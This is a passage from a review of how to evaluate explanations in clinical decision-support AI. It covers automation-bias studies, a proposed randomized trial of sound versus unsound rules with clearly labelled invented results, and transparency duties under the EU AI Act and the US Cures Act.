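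Expertise and training do not always protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those given error-free suggestions. Consulting the suggestions was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so. The trial appears to be the one reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Because it compared wrong advice with correct advice, it shows that errors in the advice affected physicians' diagnoses, but not whether explanations made this worse.

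Explanations sometimes add little to the benefit of the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with AI predictions and 88.5 percent with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

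### Showing whether the rules and the model agree

A warning that the rules and the statistical model disagree helps only if people act on it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested something close to such a warning with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. An AI system combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on technical specifications, and some participants saw both assessments as well as the combined advice.

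The combined advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, but seeing that the assessments disagreed did not change people's decisions.

In a hybrid, agreement can be informative, as it was for the 200 invented patients, so it would justify some extra trust. It is worrying, however, that people ignored disagreement. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and explaining what a conflict means for reliability. For example, a hybrid could display a note that the model is right in only 70 percent of cases like this one. A separate study would need to test whether clinicians respond to such a note.

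### A trial that could show whether rules help catch errors

Most of the trials above vary whether the advice is right, but not whether the rule offered to explain it is sound. An evaluator needs to vary both. Here, a sound rule is precise, uses correct facts and makes medical sense. An unsound rule has a fault that a careful clinician could find, such as an irrelevant condition or a value that contradicts the patient's record.

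A rule can be sound or unsound whether the label is right or wrong. For example, the creatinine rule may accompany a wrong label for a dehydrated patient, and the unsound rule about dialysis appointments usually accompanies a right label.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* comes close to this design by sorting a language model's answers by whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. Physicians followed wrong diagnoses at least as often when the explanation was also wrong. When the model gave a list of possible diagnoses and its first choice was wrong, physicians followed that choice in 63 percent of cases with a correct explanation and 80 percent of cases with an incorrect one. With standard output, the figures were 25 and 31 percent. But the bad explanations were the model's own errors, so the cases that had them may have differed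 in other ways. With rules, the evaluator can assign good and bad reasons to the same patient.

A trial could run like this:

1. Assign clinicians at random to one of three groups, which see no advice, the prediction alone, or the prediction with a rule.
2. Give each clinician 24 patients with known diagnoses. For clinicians who receive advice, 18 predictions are right and 6 are wrong. In the group with rules, half the rules of each kind are unsound.
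3. Rotate the versions, so that each patient appears with a right prediction for some clinicians and a wrong one for others, and with both kinds of rule.
4. Record the clinician's final diagnosis and confidence, then ask what the system would have predicted if the value in the rule had been normal.
5. Compare the groups separately for each combination of prediction and rule.

The group without advice is necessary because clinicians make some of the same mistakes as the AI on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 56.9 percent of cases when they could see it and 40.4 percent when it was hidden. The difference was not significant, and counting every match as over-reliance would have greatly exaggerated the problem.

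The ratio of 18 right to 6 wrong predictions comes from *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. Participants were not told how often the AI was right, and its errors were made plausible enough to need checking. Unsound rules need to be plausible too, because an absurd rule would make the test too easy. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* created faulty explanations by shuffling which measurement went with which contribution. Experts then checked that none of the results described a rare but plausible case. For a hybrid, the best source of unsound rules is probably the list of faulty rules that the evaluator has already found in the rule base.

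A test should follow the same order of steps as the clinic will when it uses the system. In the skin disease study that Zewe describes, people deferred more to the AI when they saw an explanation before making their own diagnosis.

Here are two invented results. The shares in the second column are what the evaluator expects in ordinary use, not the shares in the trial:

| Prediction and rule | Share in ordinary use | Followed without rule | Followed with rule, result A | Followed with rule, result B |
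|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound | 75% | 80% | 84% | 86% |
| Right, unsound | 5% | 80% | 65% | 84% |
| Wrong, sound | 10% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Wrong, unsound | 10% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| **Correct decisions overall** | | **74%** | **78%** | **77%** |

(With two possible labels, a clinician who rejects a wrong prediction makes the correct decision.)

Overall accuracy rises in both results, but the rules help clinicians catch errors only in result A. In that result, clinicians follow 42.5 percent of wrong predictions with rules and 50 percent without them, and the improvement comes from the unsound rules. In result B, the rules make clinicians follow every kind of prediction more often, and accuracy rises only because most predictions are right. The students' results in Khanna and colleagues' experiment resemble result B.

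To show that rules help clinicians catch errors, a trial must find that when clinicians see the rules, they follow fewer wrong predictions without following fewer right ones overall. If this drop occurs mainly when the rules are unsound, clinicians are probably judging the reasons and not just becoming more suspicious.

Result A also has a drawback, because an unsound rule makes clinicians reject some correct predictions. The benefit depends on how often unsound rules accompany wrong predictions in practice. If they accompanied correct predictions just as often, showing them would mislead clinicians about as much as it warned them. The evaluator therefore needs to combine the trial's results with the shares from ordinary use.

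Such a trial needs many more people than the preference studies had. Suppose decisions by the same clinician have a correlation of 0.1, and the evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level. Detecting the fall from 50 to 30 percent for unsound rules would take about 36 clinicians in each group. Detecting the fall from 50 to 42.5 percent for all wrong predictions would take about 170.

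### What reporting guidelines and laws ask for

Jung and colleagues reported their study according to STARE-HI, a general guideline for evaluations in health informatics. CLIX-M, a 2025 checklist, specifically covers explanations in clinical decision support. Checklists make it easier to see what researchers measured, but completing one can't make up for a study design that never gives clinicians wrong advice.

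The European Union's AI Act of 2024 generally treats AI for clinical decision support as high-risk. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". This wording does not require a rule beside every prediction, though Khanna and colleagues quote it as a mandate for explanations. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, and mentions the tendency to rely too much on its output. These duties will not apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027. A trial that includes some wrong predictions would directly test whether clinicians can use a system appropriately, whereas preference ratings would be weak evidence of this.

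In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. For a hybrid classifier, this review requires knowing which part set the label. If the statistical model set it, a creatinine rule that happens to agree is not the basis for the recommendation.
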